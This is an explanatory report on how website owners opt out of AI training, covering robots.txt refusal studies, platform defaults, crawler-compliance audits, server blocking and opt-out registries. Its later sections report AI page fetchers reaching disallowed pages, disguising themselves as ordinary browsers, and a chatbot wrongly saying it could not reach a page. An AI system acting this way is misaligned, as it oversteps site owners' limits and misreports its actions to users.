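Most research on opt-outs has counted signals without examining who set them. In the best-known early count, *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied websites whose text appears in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections that developers use to train language models. They chose the 2,000 sites that contributed the most text to each collection, about 3,950 in total after removing duplicates, and a random 10,000 from the 10.1 million domains common to all three. They used monthly copies of the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service from the Wayback Machine, a web archive, covering January 2016 to April 2024.

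The researchers measured text in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They counted a site's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt closed the whole site to at least one crawler from a group of AI developers and web archives. About 1% of all tokens were restricted in mid-2023, and between 5% and 7% were by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. These larger figures describe the sites that matter most to AI developers and are a poor guide to ordinary ones. Of the top 2,000 sites, 26.5% had a restrictive robots.txt, compared with 3.4% of sites in the random sample.

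A site's terms of service often differed from its robots.txt file. Terms restricting crawling or AI use covered about 45% of the tokens in C4, far more than robots.txt did. Longpre and colleagues report that in 35.1% of cases a site's terms forbade crawling but it had no robots.txt, and in 20.3% it had a restrictive robots.txt but no terms. These figures seem to conflict with their finding that nearly all the largest sites had both documents by 2024, so they are safer as a sign of how often the two differ than as a count of missing files. A site owner who writes a prohibition into the terms may believe she has refused, but most automatic crawlers ignore terms.

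Some site owners named the wrong crawler in robots.txt. On 4.5% of sites, the file blocked `anthropic-ai` or `Claude-Web`, which Anthropic told the researchers were not its crawlers, but did not mention its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

Later studies used different sites and tests, so their figures do not form one trend. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million sites Chrome users visit most. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, sampled young software and finance companies. These researchers run a business that measures how visible sites are in AI answers, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

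| Count | Sites | Share that refused |
|---|---|---|
| *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, October 2024 | 40,455 consistently popular sites | 12–14% of those in the top 5,000, 8–10% of the rest |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, August–September 2025 | Top million sites | 10.6% blocked GPTBot (25.2% of the top thousand, 4.0% of shopping sites) |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, 2025 | News and misinformation sites with a robots.txt | 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites blocked an AI crawler |
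| Mehri and colleagues, October 2026 | 569 startup sites | 3.2% blocked a training crawler |

Refusal has kept growing among reputable news publishers, from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025 by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' count. It is still uncommon elsewhere. Sites with valuable text, a lawyer and someone who looks after the server refuse most often. An individual creator's portfolio is more like the sites in the random sample.

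### Who wrote the signals on five national webs

Lawenda's study of November 2026 is the first on this scale to trace who set the refusals. In October, Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September 2026, plus domains from some additional sources for Poland, and reached 3,445,751 sites.

A site counted as refusing if its robots.txt blocked a generative AI crawler by name from the whole site. It also counted if it had a `Content-Signal` line with `ai-train=no`, a `noai` tag, a TDMRep reservation, or a plain-language refusal in one of a few standard files. A rule blocking all crawlers did not count, because it does not mention AI.

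Lawenda then compared each robots.txt with the templates of known platforms and sorted the refusals by origin. In a vendor default, the platform writes the refusal unless the owner changes it. In a vendor option, the platform writes it only if the owner switches it on. Lawenda classed a file as shared if it matched no template but was byte-for-byte identical on two or more sites, which usually indicates a plugin or a copied list. All other files were classed as individual.

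Only 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, refused. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of the refusals on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries, where individual files were the largest group. A check found that software had generated 43% of the individual files, so these too were often not the owner's own work.

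The most telling comparison is between settings that refuse unless the owner objects and settings that the owner must find and switch on.

| Service | If the owner does nothing | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, online shops in Poland | The site refuses | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, online shops in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary | The site refuses | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | No refusal | 0.32% to 2.09% |
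| Squarespace's AI setting | No refusal | 0.19% |

Archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops show that the refusal line first appears on 23 of them between August and September 2026, which suggests that the company released it to everyone at once. A trial shop opened in November already had the refusal selected.

The table does not come from an experiment, so Polish merchants and Squarespace customers may differ in how much they care about AI as well as in the settings they encounter. Interest clearly matters too. The share of American artists who had used Squarespace's button, 17%, is about 90 times the share among Squarespace sites in Lawenda's five countries, but most of the artists still had not used it.

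Lists drawn from Common Crawl also miss some refusals, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and seldom archives sites that block its crawler. Lawenda measured the effect in Slovakia, where the registry publishes all 493,505 registered domains, by drawing 10,000 at random. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% refused, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list had missed about a third of the country's refusals.

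Vendor defaults made up 30% of refusals in the random sample, compared with 71% on the list, while individual files made up 47%, compared with 22%. The list omits owners who block CCBot by name, because Common Crawl obeyed them, and these owners are among the most likely to have refused deliberately. The range of 15% to 78% for vendor defaults therefore probably overstates the platforms' share. Nobody knows the size of the overstatement outside Slovakia, because the other four registries do not publish their domains. However, neither method detects refusals that a company such as Cloudflare enforces in its own network without changing any file.

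### The arithmetic of one default

Of the Czech sites that Lawenda reached, 3.82% refused AI training. Shoptet's template accounts for 78% of those refusals, and without them the rate falls to 0.84%.

That subtraction assumes that none of those merchants would have refused without the default, which is too strong. If the 298 refusing shops are 60.3% of Shoptet's, there are about 494 Shoptet shops per 10,000 sites. On services where site owners must switch a refusal on themselves, at most 2.1% do. At that rate, about 10 of the Shoptet shops would refuse, and the Czech rate would be roughly 0.94%. Even if one merchant in ten refused, nearly five times the highest uptake Lawenda found for such a setting, the Czech rate would reach only about 1.3%.

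So the Czech rate is more than five times the German one mostly because of a decision by one company, Shoptet. When Lawenda controls for each site's platform, the gap between the two countries shrinks from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33. From the national rates alone, it could seem that Czech creators guard their work more closely than German ones, or that Czech copyright law better encourages them to. Shoptet could reverse that impression with one software update, without any merchant changing her mind.

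These are also shops, and their pages consist mostly of product photographs and descriptions, which may belong to a manufacturer or a photographer. The mug shop's refusal could add to the national total while the illustrator's own portfolio, on a platform with no AI setting, counted as open.

A platform that refuses by default can refuse on behalf of a merchant who would have agreed, but it also protects one who objects to training and would never have found the setting. Shoptet's default is fairly mild, since it allows search and sets no preference on AI answers. IdoSell blocks AI robots until the merchant sets a switch to "yes". It is still unclear whether a default legally counts as the rightholder's own reservation.

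Keller worries more about who holds this power. Companies such as Cloudflare can change how opt-outs are signalled faster than a standards body or a single publisher can, and Cloudflare can also enforce the signal and charge crawlers for access.

### Whether silence can mean yes

For about 99 in 100 sites on Lawenda's lists, the fairness of an opt-out system depends on what their silence means.

Defenders of opt-outs mostly argue from scale. *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), a Copyright Society panel discussion, presents both opt-out and opt-in as ways to license very large amounts of content efficiently. A crawler can read one small file per site, whereas asking first would mean finding and contacting the owners of billions of pages. *Copyright & AI* (2026), on a technology trade association's blog, calls robots.txt robust and universal. It opposes marks attached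 to individual works because people can alter them, websites routinely strip them, and they do not reliably show who owns the work.

Defenders of opt-outs can add that an opt-in rule also assigns a meaning to silence, treating it as refusal and so excluding the work of everyone who would have agreed but never answered. Longpre and colleagues show that refusals already harm others. Many site owners cannot list every AI crawler, so they block all crawlers, including those that academic researchers run.

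Creators' organisations reply that the work of refusing falls on the people least able to do it. In *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026), the 23 members of the UK's Creators' Rights Alliance use the example of LAION-5B, a training set of almost 6 billion images. They call opting out every work and every copy of it "an insurmountable, if not impossible, task", and want developers to ask permission first. Australia is considering an opt-out, and the UK has dropped a similar proposal. The US Copyright Alliance's *Why AI Opt-Out Systems Don't Work* adds that an average copyright owner cannot know about every developer's system, and that the burden is heaviest for those with the most works.

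Newton-Rex and the trade association both object that metadata is easily removed. The association concludes that refusals should stay at the site level, while Newton-Rex concludes that no opt-out can work and that developers must get permission. They disagree about who should bear the burden when an opt-out signal doesn't follow a work to its copies.

Newton-Rex also points to how few people opt out. In a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said that AI companies must ask permission. Yet when the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10% did so. He attributes the gap to people not realising they can refuse. That is certainly true of some people, such as the teachers on the course platform Udemy who heard of its opt-out period only after it had ended. But the poll asked whether permission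 should be necessary, and someone who wants to be asked may still say yes, especially for money. Some AudioSparx members may have liked the deal.

A merchant who does nothing at Shoptet refuses AI training, and a business that does nothing at Squarespace allows it. Because both owners did the same thing, their inaction cannot show that one objects and the other agrees. For the same reason, a high refusal rate is poor evidence that owners object when refusal is the default. Lawenda's figures show that if owners have to switch refusal on, nearly all sites will stay open to AI training, including many whose owners would object.

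Opt-outs can't show what silent site owners want. Some have good reasons to say nothing. The startups in Mehri and colleagues' sample have websites in order to be found, and only 3 of the 569 blocked an AI search crawler. Lawenda suggests that owners of small sites may leave them open to crawlers to stay visible in AI search. Others may not opt out because they expect to be ignored. In the artists' survey, 77% of those who had just learned about robots.txt doubted that AI companies would respect it, although most of the large companies' training crawlers did so in the researchers' tests. Longpre and colleagues decline to say whether a missing restriction implies consent.

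How to interpret silence therefore depends on who is silent. A developer who takes a visual artist's silence for agreement will probably be wrong more often than right, because most of the artists surveyed want to refuse, more than half had never heard of the main tool for doing so, and most of the common hosts don't offer it. There is no comparable survey of online shops and startups, and agreement or indifference may well be common among them. Asking permission at scale is expensive, which is a serious objection to an opt-in rule, but it is no evidence that the people nobody asked would have agreed.

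Platforms could find out by asking their customers. Lawenda compares a default explained to customers, a question at sign-up, and no default at all. The explained default protects the most sites, while the question gives the best evidence of an informed choice. Cloudflare has asked new customers since July 2025 whether to block AI crawlers. But a question at sign-up reaches only the person who opens the account, so the illustrator could answer it for her own portfolio, but the shop's owner would answer it for the mugs.

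## Checking whether crawlers obey

A refusal in robots.txt works only if crawlers follow it. The file's technical standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", a line Mehri and colleagues quote. But a site's server can record every request it receives, so the illustrator can compare what crawlers fetched with what she asked them not to fetch.

### A test on one site

She needs a host that lets her edit robots.txt and download the raw server log. The test has six steps.

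1. Leave the site open for two weeks and keep the log. Without this comparison period she can't tell whether a crawler gave up the closed pages or never wanted them.
2. Close one section, such as `/sketchbook/`, and save a dated copy of the file. Closing the whole site tells her less, because a crawler that disappears may have obeyed or may have had no reason to come back.
3. Wait a day, since a crawler may work from a copy of robots.txt up to 24 hours old. Then find each crawler's first request for the new file and check that the server delivered it. If the file is missing, the standard allows crawlers to fetch anything.
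4. Log requests for another two weeks, recording the time, the page, the user agent, the server's reply and the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies its internet connection).
5. Confirm that each crawler belongs to the company whose name it uses.
6. Compare the two periods, one crawler at a time.

Some log entries will be unrelated to the test. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, removed 294,362 requests that came from three addresses, mostly their own institution's security scanners.

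Confirming a crawler's identity takes the most work, because anyone can write "GPTBot" in the user agent field. Some operators publish the IP addresses their crawlers use, and a request from any other address is suspect. When *Somesite I Used To Crawl* checked, OpenAI, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Common Crawl published theirs, but Anthropic and ByteDance did not. Without a list, a site owner can look up the name registered for an address, then check that the name leads back to the same address. This doesn't always identify the crawler. When Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* traced a visit from Claude's page fetcher, the lookup led only to Google Cloud, where anyone can rent a machine.

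### An invented example

Suppose that a crawler called PlumeBot, which doesn't exist, reads the illustrator's site. In the two weeks before the ban it makes 400 requests, 300 of them for pages in the sketchbook. In the two weeks after the ban, the log shows 180 requests under PlumeBot's name, 60 of them for the sketchbook. A compliance ratio is the share of requests that fit the rule:

compliance ratio = requests outside the closed section ÷ all requests

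For the first period this gives 100 ÷ 400, or 25%. PlumeBot had no rule to obey then, so it reached 25% by accident. For the second period it gives 120 ÷ 180, or 67%. PlumeBot seems to have obeyed most of the time, which would be odd for a program that either applies the rule or doesn't.

The illustrator then checks the 180 requests against the list of addresses that PlumeBot's operator publishes. 120 came from addresses on the list, and the other 60 came from a rented server that isn't on it.

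| Requests under PlumeBot's name | Total | To the sketchbook | Compliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 400 | 300 | 25% |
| After the ban, all | 180 | 60 | 67% |
| After the ban, listed addresses | 120 | 3 | 97.5% |
| The same, without the first day | 108 | 0 | 100% |
| After the ban, other addresses | 60 | 57 | 5% |

The three genuine visits to the sketchbook were on the first day, when PlumeBot could still have been using the old file. Without them the real crawler scores 100%, and the 67% was mostly due to an impostor, perhaps someone hoping to get past sites that admit PlumeBot. Faking a user agent like this is called spoofing. But the illustrator can't prove the requests were spoofed, because PlumeBot's operator might have sent the 60 requests from a server it left off its list.

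A score of 100% doesn't prove that PlumeBot never breaks the rule either. If a test finds no violations in *n* requests, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible violation rate at about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 2.8%. Even that figure is too low, because it treats every request as a separate trial, and a crawler normally applies one copy of the rules to many requests.

### How 130 crawlers reacted to stricter rules

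Kim and colleagues ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. They collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at their institution between 12 February and 29 March 2025, which they count as 40 days of data. The traffic included 130 bots that identified themselves by name. On one busy site, the researchers replaced a permissive robots.txt with three stricter versions, each for two weeks. They first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, then to stay within one part of the site, and finally to stay off it entirely.

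The compliance ratio has to be calculated differently for each rule. Under the waiting rule, a request complies if the bot waited long enough before making it. Under the rule that permits access to only part of the site, a request complies if it went to that part. Under a complete ban, only requests for robots.txt itself comply.

Crawlers complied less as the rules became stricter. Those that collect data for search engine optimisation, which helps sites rank higher, obeyed most. Search engine crawlers were among the least obedient. AI assistants and scrapers that collect AI training data were in between.

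Part of the fall may be because a crawler can't satisfy a complete ban by chance. A crawler that never reads robots.txt can still satisfy the waiting rule if it returns only every few hours, and the second rule if it happens to request only the permitted pages. Lower scores under the ban therefore don't show that crawlers read it and ignored it.

AI search crawlers, which build the indexes behind AI search engines, rarely read robots.txt but still scored fairly well. Luck also helps explain this, because the ratio measures only what a crawler fetched and when. Another possible explanation is that a company reads the file with one crawler and passes the rules to another. The researchers need the comparison period to separate obedience from luck. If a crawler already left 30 seconds between requests before anyone asked it to, the same gap afterward is not evidence that it obeys.

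Apple's crawler, Applebot, also dominates that category, with about 118,000 of the recorded visits, while Amazonbot made about 1,000. The main training crawlers came much less often. Across all the sites, GPTBot made 1,225 visits, ClaudeBot 684 and ByteDance's Bytespider 561. The successive rules applied to only one site, so the scores for these crawlers are based on few visits.

Kim and colleagues also concluded that apparent violations by crawlers that otherwise obey sometimes come from impostors using their names, as in PlumeBot's case. Their logs recorded who owned the network behind each request, which can show when a familiar crawler name comes from an unfamiliar network.

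### Training crawlers on two test sites

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* tested fewer crawlers under simpler conditions. The researchers built two small websites and linked to them from pages of their own so that crawlers would find them. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with a wildcard rule, and the other's disallowed each AI crawler by name. The test ran from September 2024 to March 2025.

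Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, and seven obeyed robots.txt: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Applebot, Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider fetched the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch pages for live answers, visited once without reading the file, and the researchers could not explain why.

This is the most useful result so far for an illustrator who wants to refuse training, because it covers the crawlers that collect data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. But it dates from early 2025, and most of the other crawlers on the researchers' list never visited.

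### Assistants that fetch a page on request

Sites have a harder time keeping their pages out of chatbots' live answers. In November 2024 the same researchers asked chatbots to open pages on their closed sites. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant both read robots.txt and stayed out. The researchers then tried apps from ChatGPT's store, many of which read web pages with other companies' crawlers, and identified 23 of these crawlers. One obeyed robots.txt, one tried to read the file but had a bug, one usually didn't request it, and 20 never did.

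Search Engine World, a trade site for search marketers, gave twelve assistants two secret addresses each. The site's robots.txt allowed one address and disallowed the other, and each page contained its own reference number. A tester pasted each address into the assistant's chat and asked for a summary and the number. An assistant that returned the right number must have read the page, since nothing linked to it. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the disallowed page, but the other nine did. Search Engine World ran the test only once, on one small site, so any single result could be a fluke.

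*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, run between 15 September and 10 November 2026. The researchers put test pages on their own two servers and sent questions about them through the developer APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Every address carried a tag, so they could match each logged request to the company they had asked. Claude-User, Anthropic's fetcher, almost always read robots.txt shortly before fetching pages. The researchers never saw OpenAI's or xAI's fetchers request it.

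| Test | ChatGPT | Claude | Meta AI | Grok (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, November 2024 | Read the ban and obeyed | Not tested | Read the ban and obeyed | Not tested |
| Search Engine World, date not given | Left the closed page alone | Left the closed page alone | Fetched the closed page | Fetched the closed page |
| Chen and colleagues, developers' interfaces, autumn 2026 | Never asked for robots.txt | Read robots.txt | Not in this part of the study | Never asked for robots.txt |

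Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. But their own robots.txt allowed every crawler, so they showed only which crawlers read the file, not whether they would obey a ban. Still, a fetcher that never requests the file can follow its rules only if the company gets them another way, such as from a copy saved by its search crawler. That might explain why ChatGPT passed the trade site's test. Also, one test used the chat app and the other used the developers' interface.

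OpenAI's policy also changed on 9 December 2025, when the company removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). The 2024 result is therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT does today.

Perplexity shares OpenAI's view that robots.txt need not govern visits that a person started. Google takes a similar position on Google-Agent, which it added to its list of fetchers triggered by users in March 2026. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file. The argument for exempting these visits has some force, since a person who pastes in the heron drawing's address could have opened the page in a browser, which no one would expect to read robots.txt. Chen and colleagues answer that a browser shows the page to the person, while an assistant hands it to software.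 The difference matters to the illustrator because the user may get an answer about her drawing without seeing her name, her shop or the rest of her site.

### Figures from companies with something to sell

Much of the other evidence comes from businesses that profit from the problem. TollBit licenses publishers' content to AI companies and monitors bots, so it gains if site owners decide robots.txt is too weak. TollBit reported that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. PPC Land takes the figure from Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

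TollBit counts any request to a disallowed address as a violation, whatever the operator has promised. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot, the crawler of the search company You.com, each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. These are shares of sites, so a site with one stray request counts as much as a site with thousands. The count favours little-known bots, because a bot that no site has named has no rule to break. PPC Land also reports that 9% of European sites and 26% of North American ones refuse Claude-User, but those figures measure how often sites write the rule, not how often the bot breaks it.

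Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* reports that AI scrapers and data providers follow robots.txt 97.8% of the time, a very different figure. The company, which tracks bots, argues that the rules work but cover too few of them, because the average publisher's rules name only 21% of the known AI scrapers. That conclusion suits the company, which offers site owners a tool to check their files. But the two figures can both be roughly right, because Known Agents measures bots that gather data in bulk, while TollBit measures bots that fetch a page for a user's question. The independent tests also found that training crawlers generally follow the rules better than assistants do.

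Cloudflare is the third interested party. It sells site owners protection against bots, so it benefits if they believe AI companies evade requests not to crawl. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers, a finding that *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access to web pages, cites. Cloudflare had set up new websites closed to all bots and asked Perplexity about them. It said Perplexity still described their contents, and that when Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests arrived from a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare stopped listing Perplexity as a verified bot.

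Perplexity replied that its assistant fetches pages because users ask for them and does not crawl the web in advance. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, for Perplexity's. An outsider can't tell from a log whether this is true. The first claim doesn't rebut the charge of disguise, because a company that believes users' requests are exempt from robots.txt could still identify itself when making them.

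Chen and colleagues, who don't sell crawler-blocking services, observed similar disguises at another company, xAI. Its fetcher was labeled as a browser on a Mac. It sent a median of six requests per question, and overall its requests came from addresses on more than a thousand networks.

### What the log leaves out

The illustrator's log records each request and the name that came with it. A fetcher that uses a browser's name looks like a human visitor, so her count of AI visits will be too low and her compliance ratios will cover only crawlers that identify themselves. In Search Engine World's test, eight of the twelve assistants did not use the name of a documented AI bot, and all eight fetched the closed page. Microsoft's Copilot sent no crawler of its own. Diffbot, a separate scraping company, fetched the page instead, also under a browser's name.

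Asking the chatbot doesn't help, because its answer can be wrong. The log shows that Perplexity's fetcher read one of the allowed pages, but Perplexity then answered that it could not reach the page.

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, found a way to trace which scrapers' copies of a website reach which chatbots. They built 20 websites, each with ten blanks in its text, and filled the blanks differently for every scraper that visited. One scraper might read that Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered "New York", that suggested it had received the first scraper's version. A single match could be luck, so they looked for matches across several blanks.

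Many chatbots repeated text that the researchers had shown only to search engines' scrapers. Some answered from stored copies. Once a search engine had indexed a site, adding a robots.txt ban or taking the site offline did little to keep its content out of the answers. Bingbot could therefore fetch the heron with the illustrator's permission, and a chatbot could later describe it without sending a request to her server, so her log would show no violation.

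Site owners also can't tell from their logs how often a page is used when AI companies answer from stored copies. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer one user's question from a page they fetched for another, so one line in the log may represent one answer or thousands. They also found that answers can reflect an old version of the page for 30 minutes to a day or more.

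The log also doesn't show what happens to a page after the server sends it. OpenAI says that if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, it may use a single crawl for both training and search. A site that blocks only GPTBot has to trust that pages fetched for search aren't used for training. The log also won't show a developer buying the heron in a dataset or downloading it from the fan's board. An audit of her site can catch a crawler breaking her rule, but it can't rule out that someone trained on her work.

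### Refusing at the server

Active blocking means refusing to send crawlers the page they request. The server checks the visitor's user agent, IP address and sometimes behaviour. It can then reply with an error, a CAPTCHA or a decoy page.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* estimated how common such blocking is by comparing visits to the 10,000 most popular sites as an ordinary browser with visits under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. It counted a site as blocking if only the crawler visit failed. It found 1,433 such sites, about 14%, and only 35 of them also named those crawlers in robots.txt. Studies that count refusals in robots.txt therefore miss many sites that block crawlers directly. The true share of blocking sites could be higher than 14%, since 15% of the sites turned away the ordinary browser and could not be compared.

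The illustrator can test her own host in the same way, with a browser tool that changes the user agent. If the host blocks crawlers by IP address, it may still let her in, so a successful visit doesn't prove that the real crawler could get in.

Cloudflare offers the easiest version, a setting called Block AI Bots that is available even on its free plan. In October 2024, only 107 of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites that the researchers could classify had switched it on. Cloudflare didn't publish the list of bots it blocked, so the researchers sent requests to their own test site under hundreds of names. The setting blocked 17 AI user agents but let others through.

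Disguised fetchers are harder to block. Chen and colleagues checked 100 random requests from xAI and found that only 38 came from hosting companies. A server that blocked data centres would have let most of the other 62 through, and stricter blocking would risk turning away human visitors.

Some companies use one crawler for several purposes, as Google does with Googlebot. A server can't block Googlebot's AI uses without blocking its other uses too, so to refuse Gemini training, even a site with strong blocking has to rely on Google voluntarily honoring the Google-Extended token.

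### Cloudflare's defaults since September 2026

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would sort AI traffic into three groups: search crawlers, which build an index; training crawlers, which collect material for models; and agents, such as ChatGPT-User, which act for a person in real time. From 15 September, for new domains, Cloudflare by default blocks training crawlers and agents on pages that carry advertising but allows search crawlers. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a human to see the page.

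This default protects a news site or blog funded by advertising, whether or not its owner knows the setting exists, but it doesn't protect an illustrator's portfolio that has no ads. More than a fifth of web domains use Cloudflare, so its defaults can matter more than a standard that crawlers follow voluntarily.

On the same date, Cloudflare also began treating crawlers used for both search and training according to the strictest rule that applies to them. A month earlier, PPC Land reported that customers who had blocked training, including through the old Block AI Bots setting, would also block Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot. Existing customers could opt out in their security settings before the deadline. An artist who switched on Block AI Bots in 2024 to keep her drawings out of training, and who missed the announcement, may have been blocking Google's search crawler since the change.

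Cloudflare wants companies to run separate crawlers for search, training and agents, which would remove the conflict. The new rule pressures Google and Microsoft to do so, but until the two companies do, site owners bear the consequences.

### What blocking costs

The best evidence on lost visibility comes from *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025), a study of publishers that had blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt. PPC Land reports that those publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The decline also appeared in records of people's browsing, so the lost traffic wasn't only bots.

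Zhao and Berman note that generative AI can reduce demand for news but can also send readers to publishers and help them discover articles. A publisher that blocks crawlers may lose those readers and still face lower demand, because chatbots can answer from other sources. Publishers choose whether and when to block, so it is hard to be certain that blocking caused the whole decline. An illustrator's portfolio also attracts visitors differently from a newspaper.

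Other data suggest that AI answers send few visitors anyway. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. *terms.txt* reports that when an AI summary appeared, people clicked on a source inside it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. Without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. But banning GPTBot or ClaudeBot doesn't take a site out of Google's summaries, so these figures don't measure how many visitors a site would lose through such a ban.

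How much visibility a site loses depends mainly on which crawler it refuses. OpenAI says that a site that refuses OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though it may still appear as a plain link. The site might also still receive visits from ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI doesn't promise to keep out. A site that refuses only GPTBot doesn't lose that visibility.

If the illustrator wants clients to find her, she can therefore block GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot by name at the server, leave the search crawlers alone, and use Google-Extended to refuse Gemini training. If she uses Cloudflare, she should check that its training control isn't also blocking Googlebot. Unlike a blanket block, this approach doesn't protect her against crawlers she hasn't heard of.

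## Registering works and identities that AI should not use

A robots.txt rule or a server block covers only the copy of the heron drawing on the illustrator's own site. A registry could in principle cover the drawing wherever it appears. The illustrator would record it once in a central list, and developers would check the list before training. The same list could hold her name, face and voice.

### What a registry has to do

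Somebody first has to check who is making each claim. An identity document can show that the illustrator is who she says she is, but not that she owns the heron. In most countries copyright arises without registration, so there is usually no official record to consult. Her layered working file would be good evidence, but a person would have to open one for each of her 500 pictures. Several people may also own a work together. *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Venable, reports that the registry that opened in June 2026 has not specified how it will handle jointly owned works, works made for an employer, or characters owned by a studio.

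The registry also needs a way to recognise a work when a developer comes across it. The easiest is to list the work's web address, because datasets such as CommonPool are already lists of addresses and a developer only has to compare the two. Spawning, the company behind the Do Not Train registry, chose this method. Rechecking each site's robots.txt for a billion links would add a lot of time and computing, according to Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*. An entry for the picture file's own address still applies when another site links to that file, but it stops working if the file moves, and it doesn't cover a copy that someone saved and uploaded elsewhere.

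An exact fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code that software calculates from every byte of a file. Identical files give the same code, and false matches practically never happen. Changing even one pixel gives an unrelated code, so a picture no longer matches its fingerprint once a platform resizes or recompresses it on upload, as many platforms do.

Near matching uses a cruder code that survives such changes. One common method shrinks the picture to 72 grey squares, nine across and eight down. For each pair of neighbours in a row, it records whether the left square is brighter than the right, which gives 64 yes-or-no answers. A resized copy gives almost the same answers as the original. The developer chooses how many answers may differ before the software treats two pictures as different.

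A registry number in the file's own metadata would make matching unnecessary, but only until a platform stripped it out.

The list also has to reach developers. They may never see a refusal made in a letter or on a rightholder's website, according to LexBlog's account of a 2025 study by the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). A database is meant to fix this, but developers have to know which one to check. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, a technical standards body for the news media, counts at least ten independent ways for publishers to refuse, which do not always agree. A dataset's users may also not know about refusals that its maker has received. For that reason, Common Crawl (2025) published its full list of legal opt-out requests in September 2025, but it has since marked the post as obsolete.

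Finally, the developer has to remove the matches before each training run. No list can change a model that has already finished training, so Rasin argues that a real opt-out would require companies to retrain every time someone refused.

### How many of 3,000 copies a list would catch

Suppose each of the illustrator's 500 pictures has six copies online, 3,000 in all. One is on her own site and one is on ArtStation, which we assume recompresses it. Other people posted the other four: one unchanged from her site, two resized, and one cropped or photographed on a mug. The rates at which near matching recognises copies are also assumed rather than measured: 95% for resized or recompressed copies and 20% for cropped or photographed ones.

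| Copies | Number online | Caught by her own addresses | Caught by exact fingerprints | Caught by near matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own site | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| ArtStation, recompressed | 500 | 500 | 0 | 475 |
| Reposted unchanged | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Reposted at another size | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Cropped or photographed | 500 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1,000 (33%) | 1,000 (33%) | 2,525 (84%) |

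Using the addresses and the exact fingerprints together would catch 1,500 copies, because the only copies both methods catch are those on her own site. The fingerprint column assumes that she registers the files her site serves. If she makes the easy mistake of registering the large master files on her computer instead, the exact fingerprints catch nothing.

A developer needs only one copy of a picture to train on it, so it also matters how many pictures are removed completely. Addresses and exact fingerprints leave at least three copies of every picture. If its misses are independent, near matching removes all six copies of about 86 pictures (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2 is about 17%). Most of the copies it misses are crops and mugs, which she may mind less. Not counting those, it removes every copy of about 429 pictures and leaves at least one ordinary copy of the other 71.

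Near matching also flags pictures that have nothing to do with her. Suppose a developer checks CommonPool's 12.8 billion images against a registry of 80 million entries, the size Spawning's reached in 2023. If the 64 answers for unrelated pictures were as random as coin tosses, and the software allowed up to ten to differ, two unrelated pictures would match by chance about once in 100 million comparisons. About 55% of the dataset would then match at least one entry. Allowing only four differences would reduce the false matches to about 38,000 images, but the software would miss more altered copies.

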